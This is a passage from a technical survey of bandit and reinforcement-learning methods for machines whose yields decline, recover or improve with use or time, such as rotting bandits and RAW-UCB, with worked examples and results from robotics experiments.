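If the plant uses B twice and then A twice, it earns 2.85. A would have yielded 0.25 more in the first round and 0.30 more in the second, so the dynamic regret is 0.55. But the plant has only postponed A's two good batches. The total depends on how many batches each machine gets, not their order, and two batches each earns more than any other split.

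| Batches on A | Batches on B | Total yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.40 |

Research on rested arms therefore uses policy regret:

policy regret = expected total reward of the best whole plan − expected total reward of the learner.

The best plan accounts for how its own choices change the machines. For restless arms, policy regret equals dynamic regret because no choice affects later yields.

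### Why the higher next yield is the right choice

If yields can only fall with use, the best plan in every round is to use the machine with the higher next yield. In the example this gives A, A, B, B, which collects the four highest of the eight yields in the table. The plant needs to know only each machine's next yield, not how fast the machine will wear after that.

*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) proves this with an exchange argument. The argument starts with an arbitrary plan and the first round in which that plan does not choose machine A, the one with the highest next yield.

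- If the plan uses A later, move that batch forward to this round and shift the batches in between back by one. Each machine still processes the same number of batches, so the total stays the same.
- If the plan never uses A again, drop its last batch and put a batch on A in this round instead. The other machines had no higher yield to offer in this round and can only get worse, so the total cannot fall.

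Repeating this step turns any plan into the one that always takes the highest next yield, without lowering the total. Levine and colleagues' published proof omits the first case and always adds a batch on A. In the example, this would change B, A, A, B, which yields 2.85, into A, B, A, A, which yields 2.75. Their result is still correct, because moving the existing batch instead repairs the proof.

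### Learning while machines wear out

A learner that does not know the yields has to estimate the next one from past batches. When yields decline, it at least knows that any bias in this estimate is upward, because a machine's past mean yields are never below its next one.

Levine and colleagues call this problem a rotting bandit. Their learner uses every machine M times, then always picks the machine with the highest average over that machine's last M batches. The window counts batches on the machine instead of rounds, so an idle machine's results stay in it. After a sudden drop, a machine can look too good for up to M more batches, which adds about KM to the regret over all machines. Noise in the averages adds about T/√M. The two terms are equal when M = (T/K)^(2/3), which gives regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

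In one of their simulations, one machine yielded 0.5 on average throughout, while another yielded 1 for its first 7,500 batches and 0.4 after that. Over 30,000 rounds, a version of their method had lower regret than ordinary, discounted and sliding-window UCB in all 100 runs. Ordinary UCB responds slowly to the fall. The other two respond sooner, but because they discount or drop older observations, they later try the worn machine again even though it cannot have recovered.

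*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2019) reduces the regret to order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, which is the rate for machines that do not wear. Its algorithm, FEWA, compares the machines' averages over the last batch, the last two batches, the last three and so on, and rules out any machine that is clearly behind in any of these windows.

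To see why wear does not raise the rate, compare how many batches each machine gets from the learner and from the best plan. Suppose that the learner gives some machine h batches too many. FEWA keeps using a machine only while its average over the last h batches is within about √(ln T / h) of the best next yield available. The yields that the learner misses on other machines are still unused at the end, so they were never better than that best next yield. The h extra batches therefore lose at most about

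h · √(ln T / h) = √(h ln T),

apart from the last one, which may come just after a sudden drop. All the extra batches together number at most T, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the sum over K machines to √(KT ln T). Sudden drops add at most about K times the largest fall in yield from one batch to the next. The total amount of wear does not appear in the bound.

### A window that sets itself

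A plant may not know whether its machines decline through use or with time. Seznec, Menard and their co-authors designed RAW-UCB to handle both cases without knowing which one applies. For each machine, it computes an upper bound from the last h batches for every possible h, and uses the smallest as the index:

index = minimum over h of ( average of the last h yields + √(2 ln t / h) ).

The plant then uses the machine with the highest index. The added term is the one from ordinary UCB, which the theorems allow when yields lie between 0 and 1. Past means are never below the next one, so every h gives a valid upper bound and the learner can safely take the smallest.

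Suppose A has processed 10,000 batches with a mean yield of 0.60 and then 2,000 more with a mean of 0.30. If we ignore noise, these are the bounds at round 1,000,000.

| Last h batches | Average | Added term | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 12,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The smallest bound comes from the 2,000 batches since the drop, so RAW-UCB selects the right window without a change detector. Ordinary UCB would use all 12,000 batches and estimate the machine's value at 0.60.

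The next table gives RAW-UCB's guarantees. The last column includes the constants, for two machines and a million rounds.

| Kind of decline | Regret, up to logarithms | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | √(KT) | 15,000 |
| Restless, five stable segments | √(KLT) | 33,000 |
| Restless, variation budget of 1 | (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 240,000 |

RAW-UCB does not require L, V or the horizon as inputs. For five segments, its guarantee is close to the 32,000 of EXP3.S, which requires as input how often the best arm changes. For a variation budget, its guarantee is almost five times Rexp3's 52,000 because RAW-UCB is not given V.

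Seznec and colleagues also prove that assuming rewards only decline does not improve either of the two restless rates in the worst case. A staircase that only goes down shows why. At the start of each block, every machine falls to a new common level except one, chosen at random, which stays a small step higher. The learner has to search for that machine in every block, just as it did when one machine rose.

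But K machines that never recover can add at most K to V over any horizon. The regret is therefore at most of order (KT)^(2/3), up to logarithms, so the regret per round goes to zero.

### Why the plant can leave idle machines alone

Knowing that yields can only fall helps more when the gaps between machines are fixed. In general, no learner can keep its regret logarithmic in a stable environment and also respond well to a change, because an idle machine may improve without the learner seeing it. If yields can only fall, an idle machine cannot improve, and RAW-UCB neither schedules tests of idle machines nor discards data.

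An idle machine's record can still be out of date, but only by being too favourable. If B has rusted since the plant last used it, its index is too high, so the plant returns to B too early and the new batches correct the error.

RAW-UCB therefore has logarithmic regret in every stable segment, with a main term of 8 ln T / Δ for each inferior machine. For two machines with a gap of 0.1 and five segments, the main terms total about 5,500 over a million rounds and 11,000 over a trillion. A learner that has to allow for machines improving cannot avoid regret of order √T, and √T is a million when T is a trillion.

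Seznec and colleagues tested RAW-UCB on click rates for news articles on Yahoo's front page between 6 pm and 6 am, when readers click less and less. The rates did not fall in every interval, so the theorem's condition held only roughly. With a smaller added term than the theorem requires, RAW-UCB consistently had lower regret than EXP3.S. It did about as well as a change-detecting UCB that used no forced tests, and it ran about ten times faster.

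Conditions other than decline can also make monitoring unnecessary. Seznec and colleagues note that Mukherjee and Maillard obtained a similar logarithmic bound by assuming that all arms change at the same time, so any change can be detected from the arm in use. A small, known variation budget V also helps, because Zhang's method of permanently dropping arms then works even with noisy rewards, provided it drops an arm only when its average is behind another's by more than 6V plus both margins of error.

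### When one machine wears and another rusts

RAW-UCB handles a factory where every machine wears with use, or one where every machine declines with time. Seznec and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can handle every mixture of the two kinds of machine, even without noise.

The following example gives the same bounds as their theorem. Over a million rounds, machine B yields 0.5 per round until round 500,000 and nothing after that. Machine A yields 1 per batch for its first 500,000 batches, then either falls to 0 or stays at 1. If A is going to fall, the plant should use B for the first half and A for the second, which earns 750,000. Always choosing the machine with the higher next yield would use up A first and earn only 500,000.

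During the first half, the plant cannot know whether A will wear out, because A cannot reach its 500,000th batch before that half is over. Suppose the plant uses B for n rounds in that half. If A lasts, this loses n/2 compared with using A throughout. If A wears out, the plant falls short of the best plan by at least 250,000 − n/2. At least one of these losses is 125,000 or more, which is T/8, so the regret is linear in T.

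The fall could also be gradual. If A's yield dropped by 0.0001 per batch once it began to wear, it would reach zero after 10,000 batches, and the numbers would hardly change. The problem is difficult because the plant has to know how long A will last, whereas with rested decline alone it needed to know only the next yield.

*Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) connects the arms in a graph, so that using one arm ages it and all the arms connected to it. The arms are rested if none are connected and restless if all are, because every round then ages every arm. Between these extremes, the arms may form separate groups, where using one arm ages its whole group. The simple rule of always taking the highest next yield is still optimal for such groups, and RAW-UCB has sublinear regret for a fixed amount of decline, without knowing the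 groups.

For any other pattern of connections, some declining yields force every learner to lose at least T/12. Suppose machine A shares one part with B and another with C, while B and C share nothing. Using A then ages all three machines. Whether to use A first or spare B and C depends on how long A will last, which the learner cannot know in time. Even when all the yield curves are known, finding the best plan is NP-hard for general graphs, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

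### Repairs and replacements

If someone repairs a machine without telling the operator, the problem of unseen improvement returns. If the plant orders the repair itself, it knows the date and can discard the data it collected on that machine before then.

Replacing worn machines is harder, because the plant has to find out how good each new one is. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) models this as an endless supply of arms of unknown quality, where an arm's mean falls by at most ϱ per round. In the worst case, every learner has regret of at least order ϱ^(1/3)T, or √T if ϱ is below T^(−3/2).

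A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the plant loses about 1/x in yield while finding a machine within x of the best, which is consistent with the √T rate for machines that do not wear. The machine stays within about 2x of the best for x/ϱ batches, so the loss per batch is of order x + ϱ/x², which is smallest when x is about ϱ^(1/3). If each batch lowers a machine's yield by 0.000001, the plant replaces each machine after about 10,000 batches and loses about 0.01 per batch. Wear from use did not raise the regret above √(KT) when the set of machines was fixed, but here the regret is linear because the plant must keep finding good replacements.

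### Machines that recover when they rest

Some machines overheat with use and recover when idle. In *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021), an arm's mean reward depends on the time since the learner last used it, and never falls as that time grows. The order of the batches therefore matters as well as their number.

Suppose that A yields 0.2 if the plant used it in the previous round, 0.6 after one idle round and 1.0 after two or more, while B always yields 0.5. A plant that always picks whichever yields more in the next round alternates between the two and earns 0.55 per round on average. If it uses A only every third round and B otherwise, it earns 0.67.

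For this reason, *Recovering Bandits* (2019) measures regret against plans that look several rounds ahead. It also points out that methods such as EXP3 are designed to match the best single arm, which is a poor target here because always using A earns 0.2 and always using B earns 0.5. The closest earlier work it describes assumes that rewards follow a formula with unknown parameters, and gives a regret bound of order log T divided by the square of a gap. That gap depends on the smallest difference between the arms' rewards at any time, so the bound can be very large.

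### Machines that improve with use

A new machine may need running in before it reaches its full yield. If yields can only rise with use, Heidari and colleagues show that the best plan uses a single machine throughout. That machine is hard to identify because its early batches may look worse than those of the other machines. In *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022) prove that every learner loses at least about γT/12 over T batches in the worst case, where γ is the most that one batch can raise the yield.

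Researchers therefore usually assume that each improvement is no larger than the one before. If A's yield has just risen from 0.400 to 0.401 and 300 batches remain, its final yield will be between 0.401 and 0.701. Without noise, the learner can compute such a range for every machine and drop a machine when its highest possible total is below another's lowest. Heidari and colleagues prove that the regret of this method is at most K times the number of batches per machine needed to identify the best one. For any fixed set of yield curves, this bound grows more slowly than T.

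*Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) nevertheless proves that for every horizon T, some pair of machines forces a loss of at least about T/64. The two results are compatible because the improvement curves that force this loss differ from one horizon to the next. A machine may improve steadily for half the horizon and then either level off or keep improving, so the plant cannot tell which until a large part of the horizon has passed.

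Noise makes the problem harder still. An estimate of the slope from h batches has an error of order h^(−3/2), and projecting it over T rounds multiplies the error by T. The projection is useful only when h is at least about T^(2/3), or 10,000 batches per machine in a million rounds. Fiandri and colleagues prove that regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable with noise. Their learner achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the n-th batch raises the yield by at most n^(−c) with c above 3/2. For c between 1 and 3/2 the rate is T^(1/c), and for smaller c the regret bound is linear in T.

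### Wear that depends on speed

The models above measure wear by the number of batches, but a hard batch may wear a machine more than a gentle one. Suppose a machine fails after 300 units of wear. At high speed, each batch yields 1.0 and adds three units of wear. At low speed, each batch yields 0.6 and adds one unit. Over 300 rounds, always choosing the option with the higher next yield means running at high speed, which yields a total of 100 before the machine fails. Running at low speed yields 180.

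If both speeds caused the same wear, they would form one group in the model of Genalti and colleagues, and the simple rule would be optimal. Their graph shows whether one action ages another but not by how much, and they leave weighted connections to future work. If the plant can measure the machine's condition, it can instead include it in the state of an MDP. Wear is then an ordinary transition, and the MDP is stationary as long as the same use in the same condition always has the same probabilities of wear.

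## How do learning systems cope with gradual wear in experiments?

Plant operators usually can't measure how worn a machine is, whether friction is building up in a joint, gears are developing slack (called backlash), or a sensor's readings are drifting from the true value. They see only the machine's behavior and the resulting rewards, which can take time to reflect the damage.

Suppose a valve must hold machine A's pressure at a set point. In each round, the controller reads the pressure error e and commands a correction of −e, and then a normally distributed disturbance with variance 1 shifts the pressure. A new valve makes the full correction, but a worn valve of strength b makes only a fraction b of it, so the next error is (1 − b)e plus the new disturbance. The long-run variance of the error is 1/(1 − (1 − b)²).

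| Valve strength b | Variance of the error | Rounds with an error larger than 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.27% |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.94% |
| 0.25 | 2.29 | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 19% |

Losing the first tenth of the valve's strength raises the variance by only 1 per cent. The plant needs about 80,000 rounds to detect that rise from the errors alone, at two standard errors. It needs only about 400 to tell a strength of 0.9 from 1 if it compares each command with the change in pressure that follows. This is an argument for modelling the machine instead of watching only its reward.

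A biased sensor is harder to detect because the controller holds the reading at the set point while the actual pressure differs from it. If the plant also computes the reward from that sensor, neither the reward nor a model fitted to the readings reveals a constant bias.

### Stable does not mean near-optimal

The valve is stable at every strength in the table, since its errors never grow without limit. A classical result in control theory guarantees that a system like this, if it is linear and stable when frozen at any instant, remains stable as long as it varies slowly enough. The speed condition is essential, as *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems* (2019) points out, citing early studies of slow variation by Desoer and Rosenbrock.

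Suppose a machine has two errors, x and y, and two settings. Under the first setting, the next x is twice the current y and the next y is zero. Under the second, the next y is twice the current x and the next x is zero. Either setting alone removes any error within two rounds. But if the settings alternate every round, starting with the first, an initial error of y = 1 becomes x = 2, then y = 4, then x = 8, and keeps doubling.

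To see why slow change is safe, let x now stand for the whole list of errors, which changes at the rate A(t)x. If the system frozen at time t is stable, there is a matrix P(t) for which the frozen system's "energy" xᵀP(t)x falls at the rate |x|². As A changes, so does P, which can add at most ‖P′(t)‖ · |x|² to the energy's rate of change. The energy therefore keeps falling as long as ‖P′(t)‖ stays clearly below 1. *The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024) uses this construction for models of neurons, and Mazenc and Malisoff, in *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems*, build such energy functions for nonlinear systems.

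This is a much weaker guarantee than low regret. At b = 0.1 the original controller is stable, but its error variance is 5.26, while a controller that commanded −10e would reduce the variance to 1. The theorem also requires the combined system of machine and controller to vary slowly. A learner that keeps revising its controller adds to that variation, so the condition can fail even when the wear is slow.

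### A pendulum that rusts

DARLING's drifting benchmarks had either a finite table of states or linear structure. Physical machines have continuous states and usually lack linear structure. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed learner that still receives a reward should never stop learning, and illustrate this with a simulated machine that wears.

The learner applies torque to a hinged rod to swing it upright and keep it there. It observes the rod's position and angular velocity but not the damping, which is a resistance proportional to velocity. The damping grows roughly with the square of elapsed time, plus some noise, so this is restless change. Each run is a single episode of 250,000 steps without resets.

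The continual learner uses Sarsa(λ), a standard method that updates its action-value estimates after every step, and keeps the step size constant. Every 30,000 steps, Behdin and colleagues copy its current policy and run it without further learning. The copies match the learner on an ordinary pendulum once it has converged, but they fall behind on the rusting one because they never learned the larger torques that a stiffer joint requires. The continual learner keeps up. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

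The joint goes from free to stiff within a single run, so the drift is fast, and it also speeds up. If the damping starts at zero and grows exactly quadratically, it rises 15 times as much between steps 210,000 and 240,000 as in the first 30,000 steps. Copies taken at a fixed interval therefore go out of date faster as the run continues.

Behdin and colleagues call this a toy problem, and no theorem covers the learner. They describe periodic retraining as a sawtooth, in which performance falls until someone retrains the policy and then recovers. They do not test a policy retrained on a schedule, and the frozen copies are only a rough substitute for one.

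Retraining on a schedule may be good enough when wear is slow. Suppose the plant re-tunes the valve's controller every H rounds, at a cost equivalent to 100 units of squared error, and the valve loses 0.000001 of its strength per round. Shortly before a re-tuning, the correction is too small by a share of about 0.000001H, and the excess variance is roughly the square of that. Averaging over the cycle and adding the cost of re-tuning gives a loss per round of

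100/H + (0.000001H)²/3,

which is smallest at H ≈ 53,000. The loss is then about 0.003 per round, or 0.3 per cent of the variance that even a perfect controller cannot avoid. A continual learner would have to lose less than that to its own exploration and noisy updates to be worth having. Faster wear or costlier retraining would strengthen the case for it.

### Keeping old data out of the model

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides both a guarantee and experiments. The learner fits a model of how the machine responds to commands, then plans with it. The dynamics may change between episodes but not within them, and a variation budget P limits the total change over N episodes. The norm that measures each change depends on the change's roughness as well as its size.

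The guarantee is for Gaussian-process models, which give a standard deviation with every prediction. The standard deviation shrinks as data accumulate, even if the machine has worn since the data were collected. If a learner keeps all its data, its predictions can therefore be wrong by much more than their standard deviations suggest. Iten and colleagues correct for this by adding to the usual margin of error a term proportional to the drift since the oldest episode in the buffer. To limit that drift, they consider either emptying the buffer every p episodes or keeping only the last p episodes. In either case, the learner chooses the policy with the highest sum of predicted return and a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain.

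Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order

N√(γ³/p) + γp^(3/2)P,

where γ measures how complex a function the model has to learn from p episodes. For common models γ grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. If we ignore it, the terms balance at p = √(N/P), and the regret is of order P^(1/4)N^(3/4). These are the exponents that Cheung and colleagues obtained with confidence widening. The usual balance of noise and bias would give P^(1/3)N^(2/3), but here the proof multiplies the bias by an extra √p. If wear continues forever at a rate ρ per episode, the best buffer holds about ρ^(−1/2) episodes and the loss per episode stays at about ρ^(1/4).

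Iten and colleagues conclude that a learner must limit old data when change is persistent. Their evidence that a learner with an unlimited buffer fails comes from their experiments. Their theorem gives an upper bound, so it does not show that such a learner must fail.

In the first test, the maximum torque available to a simulated pendulum began to fall at episode 10, eventually reaching half its original value. The learner that kept all its data had linear regret afterwards, while both learners with limited buffers recovered. Most of the other tests replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty, a version the guarantee does not cover. In these tests, the simulated robots' motors weakened exponentially towards a minimum strength, which was a fifth of the original for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

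| HalfCheetah setting | Decay rate per episode | Episodes to complete half of the decline | Share of the decline in the first 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.002 | 347 | 33% |
| Medium | 0.005 | 139 | 63% |
| Fast | 0.007 | 99 | 75% |

The buffer held 200 episodes, so even in the slow setting it could span a third of the decline. Both limited buffers still had much lower regret than the unlimited one at every rate. Using one buffer length for all three rates is consistent with the theorem, because the three settings have the same P over a long enough run.

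Iten and colleagues also tested a real radio-controlled car that had to slide into a parking space. After episode 14, they cut its maximum throttle to 25 per cent over three episodes. By episode 30, the learner that emptied its buffer could park without sliding, while the one that kept everything could not. But the change was closer to a jump than to gradual wear, and the experimenters imposed it through the controls. The timing was also favourable, because the buffer was emptied every 15 episodes and one emptying fell just as the decline began. The experiment shows that old data can do harm on real hardware, but it does not show that a schedule chosen without knowledge of the change would do as well.

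Emptying the buffer is a form of periodic retraining, so retraining is the method under test here, not the baseline. Retraining need not start from scratch. In the simulations, the learner also periodically moved its network parameters 20 per cent of the way towards fresh random values. Larger moves worsened performance, especially when applied to the policy.

### Does slow drift call for stability or for relearning?

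A neural network has to be plastic enough to learn new behaviour but stable enough not to overwrite what it has already learned. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) ask whether plasticity or stability matters more when change is gradual. They simulate a robot walking through four slippery rooms, and four walking or running bodies. The robot's chance of slipping varies over time, and the bodies' mass changes every ten episodes. Both mostly follow noisy sine waves.

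To favour plasticity, they reset either the network's last layer, once, halfway through training, or its least-used units throughout. To favour stability, they use two methods. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that have been important so far. Synaptic consolidation gives the network a chain of slower and slower copies of its weights, u₁ to u_K. The learner trains only the first copy directly, and each copy then moves a little towards its neighbours:

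change in u_k = a(u_{k−1} − u_k) + b(u_{k+1} − u_k),

where the rates a and b become smaller further down the chain. The first copy follows recent experience, while the later ones remember older experience and pull the first copy back towards it.

Both stability methods outperformed the resets. The best results came from applying the chain to successor features, which predict the features of the states that the learner will visit, while a separate set of weights represents the rewards of those features. Six or nine copies worked better than three. When the mass varied by only a quarter of the largest amount tested, however, the chain worked better with ordinary action values than with successor features.

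These results do not carry over directly to wear. A sine wave returns to its old values, so remembering how to move a heavy body becomes useful again. Chua and colleagues also tried a non-periodic wave and a random process that tends to return to its average. Consolidation still helped, but neither process moves permanently in one direction. Under one-way wear, a copy of the weights with a memory of 10,000 rounds always lags by about 10,000 rounds of wear. The study also measures performance instead of plasticity, has no regret guarantee, and does not compare its methods with full retraining on a schedule.

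Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare kinds of change more directly in *Tracking Drift*. They ran four standard deep-learning algorithms on the same simulated tasks with no change, sudden changes, linear drift and other patterns. The table gives the share of cumulative reward each algorithm lost relative to its own run without change, for tasks in two physics simulators.

| Algorithm | MuJoCo, sudden | MuJoCo, linear | Isaac Gym, sudden | Isaac Gym, linear |
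|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 33% | 24% | 42% | 31% |
| PPO | 25% | 27% | 46% | 28% |
| SQL | 35% | 34% | 49% | 38% |
| MEow | 27% | 23% | 31% | 23% |

Linear drift did less damage than jumps in seven of these eight comparisons, and in all four on a simpler navigation task. This is some evidence against the idea that drift is harder for practical learners, but the measure does not adjust for the size of the changes. Even if both end at the same point, the environment spends less time far from its starting point under linear drift than under a jump.

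Wang and colleagues' method adjusts how randomly the learner acts. More randomness helps it find a new optimum but loses reward while nothing changes. If the loss from drift is proportional to ξ/λ and the loss from randomness to λ, where ξ is the speed of drift and λ the weight on randomness, the best λ is proportional to √ξ. The learner cannot observe ξ, so it uses the errors in its reward predictions as a signal of drift. The method usually reduced the loss from drift, but not always. For SAC on MuJoCo, for example, the loss from linear drift stayed at 24 per cent because the method improved performance about as much without drift as with it. The regret guarantee applies to a planner with a finite table of states, not to the deep networks used in the experiments. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with periodic retraining.

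### Estimating the wear

A learner can also leave its policy alone and estimate the machine's condition, as in the valve example. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives the policy a numerical estimate of each joint's health. Its simulations weaken joints by scaling down the commands that reach them. Under heavy degradation, the method earned an average return of 40.50 on Cassie, a two-legged robot, compared with 3.94 for a policy trained only on healthy joints. It also outperformed policies trained with weakened joints but no health estimate, which is better evidence that the estimate itself helps. These tests vary how worn the joints are, so they provide less evidence about how well a learner follows wear as it develops.

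Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, study machines that cannot measure their reward after deployment. Their learner first trains a model on many simulated environments. After deployment, it freezes the parts that interpret sensor readings and predict rewards, updates only the part that predicts the effects of actions, and trains its policy inside the updated model. They test it on severe simulated failures, not slow wear. The approach also depends on stable sensors, because the frozen parts will misinterpret readings that drift.

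*Few-Shot Adaptation to Non-Stationary Environments via Latent Trend Embedding for Robotics* (Fujii, Kameda and colleagues, 2026) uses real data from robots that pick up portions of chopped onion and chili in three factories. Food that looks the same can yield different weights because its moisture and density vary, and the camera cannot detect either. The network's parameters stay fixed, but it takes an extra input, a hidden state estimated from five to ten new samples. The method assumes that this state moves at a roughly constant velocity. This assumption is close to the smoothness that lowers the regret rate in bandits, and it lets the learner project a trend instead of only averaging over it.

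The data consist of 20 sequences of 45 grasps each, and Fujii and colleagues held back two sequences for testing. The estimated states follow smooth paths, and the test sequences' states fall within the range of the training data. But the researchers do not report whether the estimates improved the predicted weights, compare the method with retraining, or prove a guarantee. The drift is also in the food, not the robots. A machine that wears beyond anything in its training data would need a state outside the known range.

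### Ageing in real hardware

Soft robots age quickly enough to show real wear. Chin, Majidi and Gupta (2024), in *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection*, describe a foam manipulator that pushed an object by repeating a fixed series of commands. Sunlight aged the foam until the same commands no longer completed the task. They do not report how fast the foam aged, and they do not test a learner that adapts to the ageing.

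Such data takes a long time to collect. In their main experiment, motor-driven soft fingers learned to turn a knob entirely on the hardware, at about five seconds per step. After 125,402 steps, or a little over a week, a finger failed at its hinge and the researchers replaced it. At that rate, a million rounds, the horizon of most examples so far, would take 58 days. One machine can also undergo both kinds of change, since its material ages gradually but a hinge can break suddenly. Chin and colleagues accordingly divide changes in a robot's dynamics into trends, events and cycles.

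They also swapped fingers made of different materials between policies. A policy trained on stiff urethane fingers worked better on soft silicone fingers than a policy trained on silicone. Chin and colleagues suggest that the softer material slowed learning by making the results of actions noisier. Retraining on the current hardware therefore does not always help, because a worn machine may also be harder to learn on. But this was a sudden change of parts rather than gradual wear, and each combination was tested only ten times.

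### Staying safe while adapting

Wear can increase safety violations more than it reduces average performance. When the valve has lost half its strength, its error variance is only a third higher than when it was new, but errors larger than 3 are three and a half times as common. A learner that waits for its reward to fall before adapting may already be breaking the safety limit too often.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, test whether learners can adapt, remember and stay safe at once. In two of their three simulated benchmarks, running robots with a speed limit lose and regain legs every million steps. In the third, a robot arm switches between tasks and must not tip over a coffee mug. On HalfCheetah, PPO earned the most reward but had a speed-violation cost of 7,368. CPO, a method designed for safety,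 reduced the cost to 496 but forgot more. When an earlier condition returned, CPO's performance had dropped by 59 per cent of the reward range, compared with 24 per cent for PPO.

Coursey and colleagues combine elastic weight consolidation with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. On HalfCheetah, this reduced the cost to 393 and forgetting to 18 per cent, but the reward was about a fifth lower than PPO's. On the robot arm, it succeeded in only 14 per cent of attempts, compared with 89 per cent for PPO. The penalty can discourage the learner from doing the task as well as from causing accidents.

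Coursey and colleagues deliberately leave out gradual change, which they regard as less challenging than abrupt change. They give no regret guarantee for their methods and do not compare them with retraining on a schedule. The learner also receives a signal when each condition ends, and it then saves its policy and calculates which weights to protect. Gradual wear has no such endpoint, so the learner would have to decide for itself when to save a policy and how long that policy remains safe to use.
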